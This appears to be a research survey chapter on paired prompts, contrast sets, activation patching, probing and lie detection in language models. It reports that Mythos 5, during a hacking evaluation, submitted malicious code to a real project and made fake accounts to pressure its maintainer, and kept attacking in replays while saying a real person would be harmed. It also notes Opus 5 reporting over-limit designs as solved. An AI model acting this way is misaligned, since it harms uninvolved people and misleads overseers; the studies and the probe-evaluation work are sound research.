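Pairing can also give a clearer result from the same number of trials. When Yang and Wang reworded the instruction about when to decline, Opus 5 went from rejecting 3 of 20 impossible beams to rejecting 10 of the same 20. Seven verdicts changed, all to rejection, which gives a *P* of 0.016. If they had used different beams for each prompt, the same totals would have given a *P* of about 0.04 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two separate groups.

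A tiny *P* makes chance an unlikely explanation for the 20 changed verdicts, but it doesn't identify the cause. The sheet contained both the limit and the word "above", and Yang and Wang acknowledge that the model may have followed the word without using the mechanics. A third prompt with only the number would help to separate the two. (They treated this comparison as secondary and made no correction for the number of comparisons. They ran about thirty, and multiplying *P* by thirty still leaves it below 0.0001.)

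All 40 designs in that comparison were impossible, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Yang and Wang therefore also tested solvable designs. Opus 5 rejected none of the 40 solvable designs it saw with the sheet. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, which they tested only on disks, rejected all 20 impossible designs with the sheet, but also 12 of the 20 solvable ones. Much of its apparent success could come from a general tendency to reject designs.

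Changing the question mattered as much as adding the sheet. When Yang and Wang asked only whether the load or speed was possible, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs, including the 21 it had accepted when asked for a full answer with the formatting note. In 10 of those 21 replies, it had stated that the design was over the limit but still reported the problem as solved. Since it could judge feasibility when asked directly, its failures came at least partly from how it handled the request for a full answer. Two other models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, each rejected all 70 impossible designs in the main experiments when asked for a full answer without any sheet.

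### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack an outside software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", but the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test.

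Perhaps the model would have stopped if it had known the person was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. During a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added statements that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They tested nine different numbers of added statements, from 0 to 16, and ran 25 replays for each.

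One set of runs measured what Mythos 5 did when it resumed the task, and another measured what it answered when asked directly about the attack. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, the model usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it continued the attack just as often. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every replay.

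When an edit has no effect, the model may have failed to process it. That is unlikely here, because the same clarifications changed the model's answers to direct questions. Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and the model then attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. So the model did respond to the summary, and an instruction had a large effect while facts about the victim had no detectable effect.

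The gap between models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question they are asked. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but was slight or absent in Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

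The replay differs from a contrast set because the attack was wrong in every version. The clarifications gave more evidence for the same correct action, and the researchers added them in random combinations. The replay can show that 16 clarifications together were not enough, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one fact.

This kind of test is also harder to interpret if the model doubts the scenario. Opus 5.5 didn't attack in any replay, but it showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, so its restraint may not carry over to real work. In a broader set of simulated hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) found that a more explicit ban on internet access made Astra's unsanctioned actions less frequent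 but didn't end them. The researchers think Astra's suspicion may have caused some of this behaviour, but not enough to remove their concern.

### Training on the edited copies

If edited copies expose a shortcut, training on them might remove it. Kaushik and colleagues tested this with counterfactually augmented data, a training set plus copies of its items edited to change the correct answer. They paid crowd workers 65 cents per edit to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, or the reverse, without unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Each edit took about five minutes. The whole project, including the inference task, cost $10,778.

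A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of other original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of edited ones, where guessing would give about 50%. Training on both kinds raised these figures to 81.7% and 92.0%. BERT, a larger model already trained on a great deal of text, had less trouble with the edited reviews even without training on them.

The improvement comes from the same cancellation as before. Editing a review doesn't change the film's genre, so "horror" appears equally often with positive and negative labels across the pairs. Genre therefore no longer helps a classifier predict whether a review is favourable.

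But the 92.0% should be read cautiously, because the same workers edited the training and test reviews under the same instructions. Edited reviews seem to share patterns that the originals lack. When Kaushik and colleagues trained the network on edited reviews alone, it got 89.1% of other edited reviews right but only 62.5% of the originals. Gardner and colleagues kept contrast sets out of training partly because a model could learn a new shortcut from them.

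A more basic problem is that a pair can't test features the editor left unchanged, even if they matter, because both items share them. For example, a sentence can contradict another by giving a different place, a different number or a plain denial. If most editors choose the denial, the pairs contain a lot of evidence about "no" and very little about places and numbers. The model may even come to rely more on "no", which was already a shortcut.

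In 2020 Huang, Liu and Bowman reported that models trained on the edited inference data generalised no better than models trained on a similar amount of unedited data, and that the edits could make models less robust on difficult examples. In 2022 Joshi and He traced the problem to a lack of variety in the edits. Training on the pairs helped models learn the features that editors had changed, but it could stop them from learning other useful features and could strengthen misleading correlations already in the data.

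One response is to make larger edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely while keeping them similar to the originals. Adding these rewrites to the training data improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than adding edits by people. A tester needs small edits to know what caused a change in the model's answer, but small edits can be a disadvantage in training, because the model also needs examples of the many other ways the right answer can change.

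## What can paired prompts show about a model's internal states?

Adding a reference sheet to a prompt changed what Opus 5 wrote about impossible beams, but the replies alone couldn't show how the model had used the sheet. Researchers who run a model themselves can also compare its activations on the two prompts.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every position, partly with information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to give every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

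Suppose two prompts are identical except that a number ends in 3 in one and 7 in the other, and each digit is a separate token. The activations before that digit are the same in both runs, because information only moves forward through the text. Any difference from the digit onwards must be caused by the digit, since nothing else changed. A model also produces the same activations each time it processes the same prompt, so this comparison doesn't have the noise between runs that affects an LLM judge's scores.

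A single pair shows the effect of changing the digit in only one context. The same change may have a somewhat different effect in a problem about buses than in one about apples, so researchers combine many pairs.

### Subtracting averages

The simplest way to combine them is to subtract one average from another. Researchers collect texts that have some property and texts that lack it, then record the activations at the same layer and position in each. The difference in means is

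*d* = mean of *h*(*x*⁺) − mean of *h*(*x*⁻)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *x*⁺ is a text with the property and *x*⁻ is a text without it. The result, *d*, is a direction in activation space. Li and Kim's grammar probe used a similar direction. To score a new text, researchers multiply each of its activations by the matching number in *d* and add up the products. They can also add a multiple of *d* to the activations while the model runs to see whether its output changes, which is called steering.

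*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes that the subtraction isolates the property only if everything else is similar on average in the two groups. If the texts with the property are three words longer on average, *d* will point partly towards length. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing as other differences that can end up in the direction. Matched pairs help because every context appears once in each group.

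*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) gives an AI agent instructions for building a direction for gender. The agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the word that carries the gender. It varies the professions and sentence structures from pair to pair so that the direction doesn't depend on one kind of sentence.

A different set of pairs might still give a different direction. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) checks this with pleased and annoyed messages on shared topics in English, Hausa and Yoruba. The researchers repeatedly split the topics into two halves, compute a direction from each half and measure how well the two agree. High agreement shows that the direction is stable, but not that it represents sentiment. If the pleased messages were usually shorter, both halves could agree on a direction that was partly about length.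 (The next section looks at this problem in probes for truth and deception.)

### Copying activations between runs

Even when a direction separates the activations of two groups of prompts, the difference may not affect the model's output. Activation patching tests whether it does by copying activations from one run of the model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. In the first, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. In the second, it processes "The Colosseum is in". In the third, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activations of one component, such as one layer's output at one position, with those saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

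The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The numbers below are invented.

| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Colosseum | 9 | 15 | −6 |
| Colosseum, with one component copied from the Eiffel Tower run | 12 | 13 | −1 |

The share of the gap that the patch restores is

(−1 − (−6)) / (4 − (−6)) = 5/10 = 0.5

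The patch reduces "Rome" from about 400 times as probable as "Paris" to less than three times as probable. The model would still answer "Rome", so a researcher who checked only the top answer would miss this change. Subtracting one logit from the other also cancels anything that raises both equally, such as a component that favours city names in general.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out a weakness of this measure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The Colosseum run starts with a strong preference for "Rome", so a patch that only damages the model will weaken that preference and look like a partial success. If a patch set both logits to 10, the difference would be 0 and the formula would give 0.6, higher than for the patch in the table, even though the patch had carried over no information about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking the two answers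 separately.

### Sufficient or necessary?

The researcher can also copy in the opposite direction, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run. This tests whether the replaced activations are necessary for "Paris", while copying Eiffel Tower activations into the Colosseum run tests whether they are sufficient to bring "Paris" back. The two tests can give different results for the same component, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two imaginary components, A and B.

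| | Eiffel Tower activations into the Colosseum run | Colosseum activations into the Eiffel Tower run |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" needs both A and B | Neither A nor B alone restores it | Either A or B alone breaks it |
| "Paris" needs only one of them | Either A or B alone restores it | Neither A nor B alone breaks it |

*PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for people outside the field, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was somewhere else. The top row shows that this can be wrong, because A may carry half of what the model needs. The situation in the bottom row also occurs in real models, where backup components can take over when a researcher disables the usual one. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

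A successful patch late in the network can also be misleading. A late component in the Eiffel Tower run has already received what the earlier layers computed about the Eiffel Tower, so patching in its activation may be enough to restore "Paris" even if the component did little of the computation itself.

### What the second prompt changes

A patching experiment can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with alternatives to the Colosseum prompt. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates where the model handles the landmark, and translating the prompt into Italian locates where it handles the language. Ending one prompt with "in the city of" and the other with "in the country of" locates where it selects which fact to recall. For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses some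 second prompts that swap the letter of the correct option and others that swap its content.

Early patching researchers often added random noise to a prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens before the first layer, instead of using a second prompt. They then looked for activations that restored the right answer. In 2023 Zhang and Nanda compared this method with replacing a token by a similar one. They patched groups of neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. The largest effect in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement, so using only noise would have given a much stronger impression that the facts were concentrated there.

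Zhang and Nanda traced part of the problem in a smaller model, GPT-2 small, using sentences for it to finish, such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". In each layer, attention heads move information between positions. Some of them copy a name into the answer, and on ordinary prompts these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the right answer became "John" and the heads behaved the same way with the names reversed. When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. The noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information.

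The choice of token also mattered. Changing the second "John" missed most of the three name-copying heads, while changing the first two names found all three with almost every technique. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens where possible and trying changes to several different tokens.

Natural prompts only partly solve the problem, because a patched run combines activations that never occur together in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three common interventions, including patching along a difference in means, pushed activations outside their normal range even when the model's behaviour looked right.

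### Patching between preferred and rejected answers

Reward models seem well suited to patching, since their data already comes in pairs. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) adapted the method to two open reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. Runs on the preferred and rejected answers replace the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum runs, and the reward replaces the logit difference.

A reward model's final activations are a sum of contributions from all its layers, and the reward is a weighted sum of those activations. Researchers can therefore divide the reward exactly among the model's components, which takes much less computation than patching each one. Nadaf tested whether this division predicts the effects of patching, using 64 components and one pair of answers each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. The division did not predict them, with an average rank correlation of −0.256 in Skywork-Reward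 and −0.027 in ArmoRM. On Skywork-Reward's helpfulness pair, a component in the last layer made the largest contribution, at 5.60 points, but patching it barely changed the reward, whereas patching a component in the first layer changed it by 30.31 points.

Nadaf's explanation is that other components can compensate for a late one, while nothing can make up for a damaged first layer. That is plausible, but the pairs may also contribute. The preferred and rejected answers are different texts, so copying a first-layer component from one to the other replaces information about nearly every word. Across 200 helpfulness pairs, the average gap between the two rewards was only 6.4 points. Unless this pair was very unusual, the 30-point shift was larger than the gap between its good and bad answers, and the copying probably put the model in a state that no real text would produce. Nadaf's software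 includes a check for such states. The correlations are only a first indication because they rest on one pair per quality, and pairs of nearly identical answers would make a cleaner test.

### A digit that a probe can't read

Patching requires control over the model while it runs, whereas a probe needs only saved activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how probing research between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information in models' activations. It adds that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information.

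Researchers use probes to find out whether a model computes intermediate results that it doesn't write down. They train a probe on the activations where the answer begins. If the probe can read the intermediate value, they conclude that the model computed it, and if not, that the model didn't. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) tested this reasoning on the simplest possible value, a digit that already appears in the question.

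The study used two ordinary language models from the Qwen2.5 family and two "looped" Ouro models, which run the same layers several times. Some researchers hope the extra passes work as hidden reasoning. From 77 school mathematics questions, Shalev Merin built 137 families of ten prompts that differed only in the last digit of one number. A standard probe predicted the digit from the activations of a single prompt. A minimal-pair probe had the same design, but Merin first subtracted each family's average activations from those of each prompt in it. Merin tested both probes on kinds of question absent from their training data, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

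| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Standard probe | Best single-prompt probe with more training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 (5,249 questions) |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.79 on average | 0.14–0.17 | 0.31 (45,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 on average | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 (5,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 on average | 0.13–0.27 | 0.52 (45,249 questions) |

So the digit was present in all four models, but a researcher using a standard probe would have concluded that it was absent. Differences between the questions hid the digit, just as a difference in topic hid a difference in quality in the worked example on scores. In Ouro-1.4B, changing the digit produced only 5% to 7% as much variation in the activations as changing the question did. When the prompts were sums that differed only in their numbers, such as "What is 247 plus 580?", a standard probe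 read both numbers with at least 96% accuracy.

The minimal-pair probe can show that the digit is present, but unlike the other probe, it can't read the digit from a new prompt alone because it needs other versions of the question. Subtracting just one other version, with a known digit, still gave an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.90. Someone using this probe to monitor a model in use would have to write and run at least one variant of every prompt.

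A successful probe is also ambiguous, because it may be detecting words in the question rather than a result the model computed. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence about park benches to the questions and varied either the number of benches or their colour. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe read the number with at least 96% accuracy and the colour with at least 99%. If every word leaves a trace where the answer begins, a probe that seems to read a computed sum may be using traces of the two numbers being added.

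The study also helps explain Zhang and Nanda's results with noise. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, replacing a word changed the activations at the last position 10 to 25 times as much, in squared size, as adding noise that changed the embedding by the same amount.

### Copied, mixed or computed?

Shalev Merin then designed a protocol to separate these possibilities. In one type of problem, a girl has 30 stickers, receives 30 more and uses 13. The answer is *a* + *b* − *c* = 47, and the model never has to write the intermediate sum of 60. The protocol varies the numbers, keeps everything else fixed, and tests whether the activations hold *a* + *b*.

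The first step tests whether the model merely holds copies of *a* and *b*. A simple probe receives only the digits of the two numbers and tries to predict the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 5. If the model held only copies, the same kind of probe could do no better using the model's activations. Higher accuracy from the activations therefore means that the model has combined the numbers in some way.

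If a model mixes *a* and *b* without adding them, their sum and their difference can be equally readable from its activations. The next step therefore uses paired problems in which a friend either gives the girl stickers or takes some away. If the model has computed the intermediate value, the activations should favour *a* + *b* in the first version and *a* − *b* in the second. After removing the copies and the final answer, Shalev Merin measured how much of the remaining variation each value explained in Ouro-1.4B.

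| | *a* + *b* | *a* − *b* | Lead of the value the problem needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend gives stickers | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Friend takes stickers | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

The average lead is 0.0045. If the model simply represented differences more strongly than sums, that would reduce the first lead and increase the second by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged. Dividing 0.0045 by the average share of the needed value, 0.007, gives about 0.64 (0.63 from the unrounded figures). To set a pass mark, Shalev Merin simulated 420 sets of activations that contained copies and a random mixture of the numbers but no sum or difference. The highest ratio among them was 0.19, and the pass mark was 0.30. (A further step, which doesn't affect the verdict, ranks the candidate against other combinations of the numbers.)

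The final step uses a narrow form of patching to test whether the model uses the intermediate value. For two problems with different intermediate values, it replaces only the part of the activations that represents the value, then checks whether the answer changes accordingly. The patch has to leave out whatever that part shares with the copied digits. In a related arithmetic task, patching without the copies changed the model's written value in 2% of pairs. A version that included the copies changed it in 30%, which had looked like good evidence that the model used the value.

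Ouro-1.4B passed the test with the twin problems, but the results don't clearly show whether it used the intermediate value, *a* + *b*. Replacing that value changed the answer in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement of the same size. The signal also made up less than 1% of the remaining variation. And because *a* + *b* equals the answer plus *c*, the model could have contained the sum even if it found the answer another way.

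Shalev Merin checked the steps on cases with known answers, and some of the steps failed. An earlier version of the twin-problem test, which compared probe accuracies, missed a value that the model was just about to write. Probes could already read random functions of the two numbers there with 99% to 100% accuracy, so the right function couldn't stand out. The revised version detected such values in two models. But in small networks trained for the purpose, it also gave a positive result at positions where nothing used the value, so a positive result is evidence only that the value is present.

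### Present but unused

The clearest example of information that is present but not used comes from a geography question. To complete "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", Qwen2.5-7B needs to identify the country without writing it. When Shalev Merin replaced the country's part of the activations at the city's name with that of another country, the model gave the other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 pairs. At the last word of the prompt, a simple classifier could identify the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards. Yet replacing the country's part of the activations there changed no answers, and neither did replacing all the activations at that position in the same layers. A classifier alone would have found the country at both positions without showing which one affected the answer.

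This distinction affects the debate over when language models work out intermediate answers. Kudo and colleagues had argued that they do so only while writing their reasoning. A standard probe of Qwen2.5-7B seemed to contradict this. It could read the intermediate answer at the end of the prompt with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. Shalev Merin tested whether the model carried that value forward when it had to answer at once. Suppose one problem adds 0 to an intermediate answer of 5, and another adds 1 to an intermediate answer of 4, so both have the answer 5. If the model carries the intermediate answer forward, copying the later activations from the second problem into the first should produce 0 + 4 = 4 instead of 5.

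That happened in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, while copying the activations at the digit that differed produced the predicted answer in 88% to 90%. So the model didn't carry the intermediate answer forward by itself, which fits Kudo and colleagues' claim. In pairs with different final answers, the same copying produced the other problem's answer in 8% of cases, so the model may carry something weakly. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the protocol couldn't settle the question.

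Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, found a similar gap in five models that take speech as input. The models classified speakers as happy, sad, angry or neutral, and were right 47% of the time on average. A probe on their activations was right 75% of the time. Some of the extra information lay in directions that don't directly affect the scores of the four answers. Peng and Nuchged swapped those directions between recordings of the same person saying the same words with different emotions. This changed the models' answers by at most about 2 percentage points more than swapping random directions did. Swapping the directions that directly affect the scores had an effect of up to 36 points.

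Some of what a probe reads also affects the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) divided activations into features and ranked them both by how much a probe relied on them and by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "true" and "false". Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed many more answers than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

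An intervention with no effect is also weak evidence that a model doesn't use a value, unless the method has detected a value that was used under similar conditions. Peng and Nuchged swapped only four directions at a time, so they could have missed information spread across more of them. One form of Shalev Merin's replacement test missed the value in two of five small networks that definitely used it, because removing the overlap with the copies had also removed most of the value.

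## Why do probes built from contrasting examples follow the wrong feature?

If every true statement in the training data ended in "Yes", a probe that seemed to detect truth could be detecting that word instead. Research on lie detection shows that closely matched pairs don't rule out all such explanations, even when the two texts differ by a single word.

### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to recover what a model represents as true even when it writes something false. They avoided human labels because people make mistakes and may be unable to judge harder questions. Instead, they used the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to a clear question.

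In their method, contrast-consistent search, the researcher writes out each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and saves the model's activations at the end of each text. The texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the word, the researcher subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A probe then turns each text's activations into a number between 0 and 1, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text, which should represent the probability that the text is true. Training looks for the probe with the smallest average loss:

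loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second measures confidence and is small when at least one probability is near 0. Without it, a probe could give 0.5 to everything. For the question about cats, four possible pairs of readings give these losses:

| *p*⁺ ("Yes") | *p*⁻ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
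|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To get an answer, the researcher averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. The top row gives 0.85, meaning "yes, cats are mammals", and the bottom row gives 0.15, meaning "no", but both rows have the same loss. The method can therefore sort questions into two groups, but it does not show which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both labellings and reported the better one.

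Across five models and ten datasets, the probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for the models' tendency to favour one answer, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy didn't fall. The probe seemed to have found something that didn't depend on what the model was about to write.

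### Banana, shed and Alice

The method assumed that few features besides truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can be. Let *h* be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't, and take a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Its loss is

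[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + [min(*h*, 1 − *h*)]² = 0 + 0

A probe can achieve the best possible score on its training objective while answering "yes" to every question about animals and "no" to the rest. The proof of this doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a simple linear probe could behave this way. In practice, both depend on which features stand out most in the activations.

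Farquhar and colleagues then tested what training does find. Using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, they asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. The accuracy of the label-free methods on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the contrast-consistent probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice, chosen at random. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. (The researchers note that the probes may only have detected whether "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the word in the answer.)

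*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how a probe can follow "Banana" even though both texts in a pair contain the word and whatever they share should cancel. A model may represent a combination of words separately from the words themselves, so that "Banana" with "positive" leaves a different trace from "Banana" with "negative". If *b* is the difference between those two traces and *s* is the corresponding difference for "Shed", normalising over the whole dataset subtracts their average, (*b* + *s*)/2. That leaves (*b* − *s*)/2 in the banana pairs and −(*b* − *s*)/2 in the shed pairs. Because the remainder has opposite signs for the two words, a probe can follow it and still be consistent and confident.

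Laurito and colleagues addressed this by grouping similar pairs before normalising. They averaged the two sets of activations in each pair, which cancels the difference in truth but keeps the shared word, then grouped the pairs by these averages and normalised each group separately. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and random added words, the accuracy of contrast-consistent search rose from 53% to 77%. The grouping didn't separate the model's knowledge from what a character would say. Describing a careful professor in the prompt raised the probes' accuracy from about 66% to 76%, with or without the grouping. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinion interfered with the probes less than the earlier experiments had suggested.

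Schouten and Bloem (2025) later found in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that the consistency term mattered less than the confidence term. On one dataset, accuracy stayed at 100% without the consistency term but fell to 66% without the confidence term. They argue that a direction along which the activations hardly vary looks consistent whatever it represents, so consistency is meaningful only relative to how much the activations vary. They also found that contrast-consistent search was unreliable on datasets whose pairs didn't isolate one feature. By then, the label-free method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) had reached 90.9% on *TruthfulQA*, a test built on common misconceptions, compared with 63.0% for contrast-consistent search.

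### Honest and dishonest instructions

Labeling which examples are honest should keep a probe from following the wrong feature, and many lie detectors built since 2023 have used labels. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe. The researcher tells a model to pretend to be an honest person in one prompt and a deceptive person in the other, then supplies the same reply in both, such as a statement that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. The researcher then trains the probe to predict from the reply's activations which instruction preceded it, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't use the truth of the finished statement.

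The prompts differ in one word, which determines whether the model is told to be honest or deceptive. A true statement obeys the honest instruction and is a likely reply to it, but the same statement disobeys the deceptive instruction and is an unlikely reply. A probe could therefore separate the examples by honesty, compliance or likelihood, and nothing in the training data favours one over the others. Leaving out the last tokens may weaken the compliance and likelihood clues, though a model can often predict how a familiar fact will end.

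*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates the problem with a game. The prompt gives the value of an access flag, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally prompts could be detecting either one.

The usual score for such probes is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. A version of Gemma 2 trained to play the game lied to rivals every time, and the probe trained on allies scored 0.006 on those trials. But a probe trained on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples,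 and since the prompt states the value, it may have read a retained copy of that value. Even so, the experiment shows that a very low score from a truth probe is weak evidence that a model has hidden or lost the truth.

### Testing truth against compliance

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for this kind of confusion in eight earlier probes. They gave three models 15 roles whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. For each of 1,486 questions, each model gave one false answer in character and one correct answer as an ordinary assistant, which makes 8,916 responses. The researchers count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says. Someone could object that a model playing a flat-earther isn't trying to deceive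 anyone, but the user reads the same falsehood either way.

In this first dataset, every false answer follows a role prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the same role prompt. In that version, the true answer is out of character and less likely than the false one, so truth conflicts with both compliance and likelihood.

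They also built three smaller tests, each of which sets truth against one other feature:

- **Likelihood:** The model sees a long quiz in which wrong answers earn points, so the next wrong answer is more likely than the right one.
- **Persona belief:** The prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", has the wrong brackets, while the wrong answer, "[11]", has the right ones.

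The table gives the AUROC of each probe on Llama 3.3 70B. The first two rows are versions of the same earlier probe.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same role prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
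| Facts after an "honest" or "untruthful" instruction | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Facts after an "honest" or "dishonest" instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
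| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Chat replies plus forced wrong answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests on this model. All but one failed the compliance test, where they usually ranked the wrong answer in the correct brackets as the more truthful. The remaining probe, built from "Are you being deceptive?", ranked every pair backwards on the persona belief test.

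The probe trained on two replies to the same prompt can't be affected by differences between prompts, and its score hardly changed when both answers followed the same role prompt. But in its training data, the truthful reply repeats information from the prompt and the dishonest reply contradicts it, so truthfulness is still confounded with agreement with the prompt. The probe scored 0.032 on compliance.

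Inserting text the model wouldn't ordinarily write doesn't alone explain why the probes failed. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.328 with the role prompt, but 0.991 when the researchers placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, even though one of the answers still came from a different prompt.

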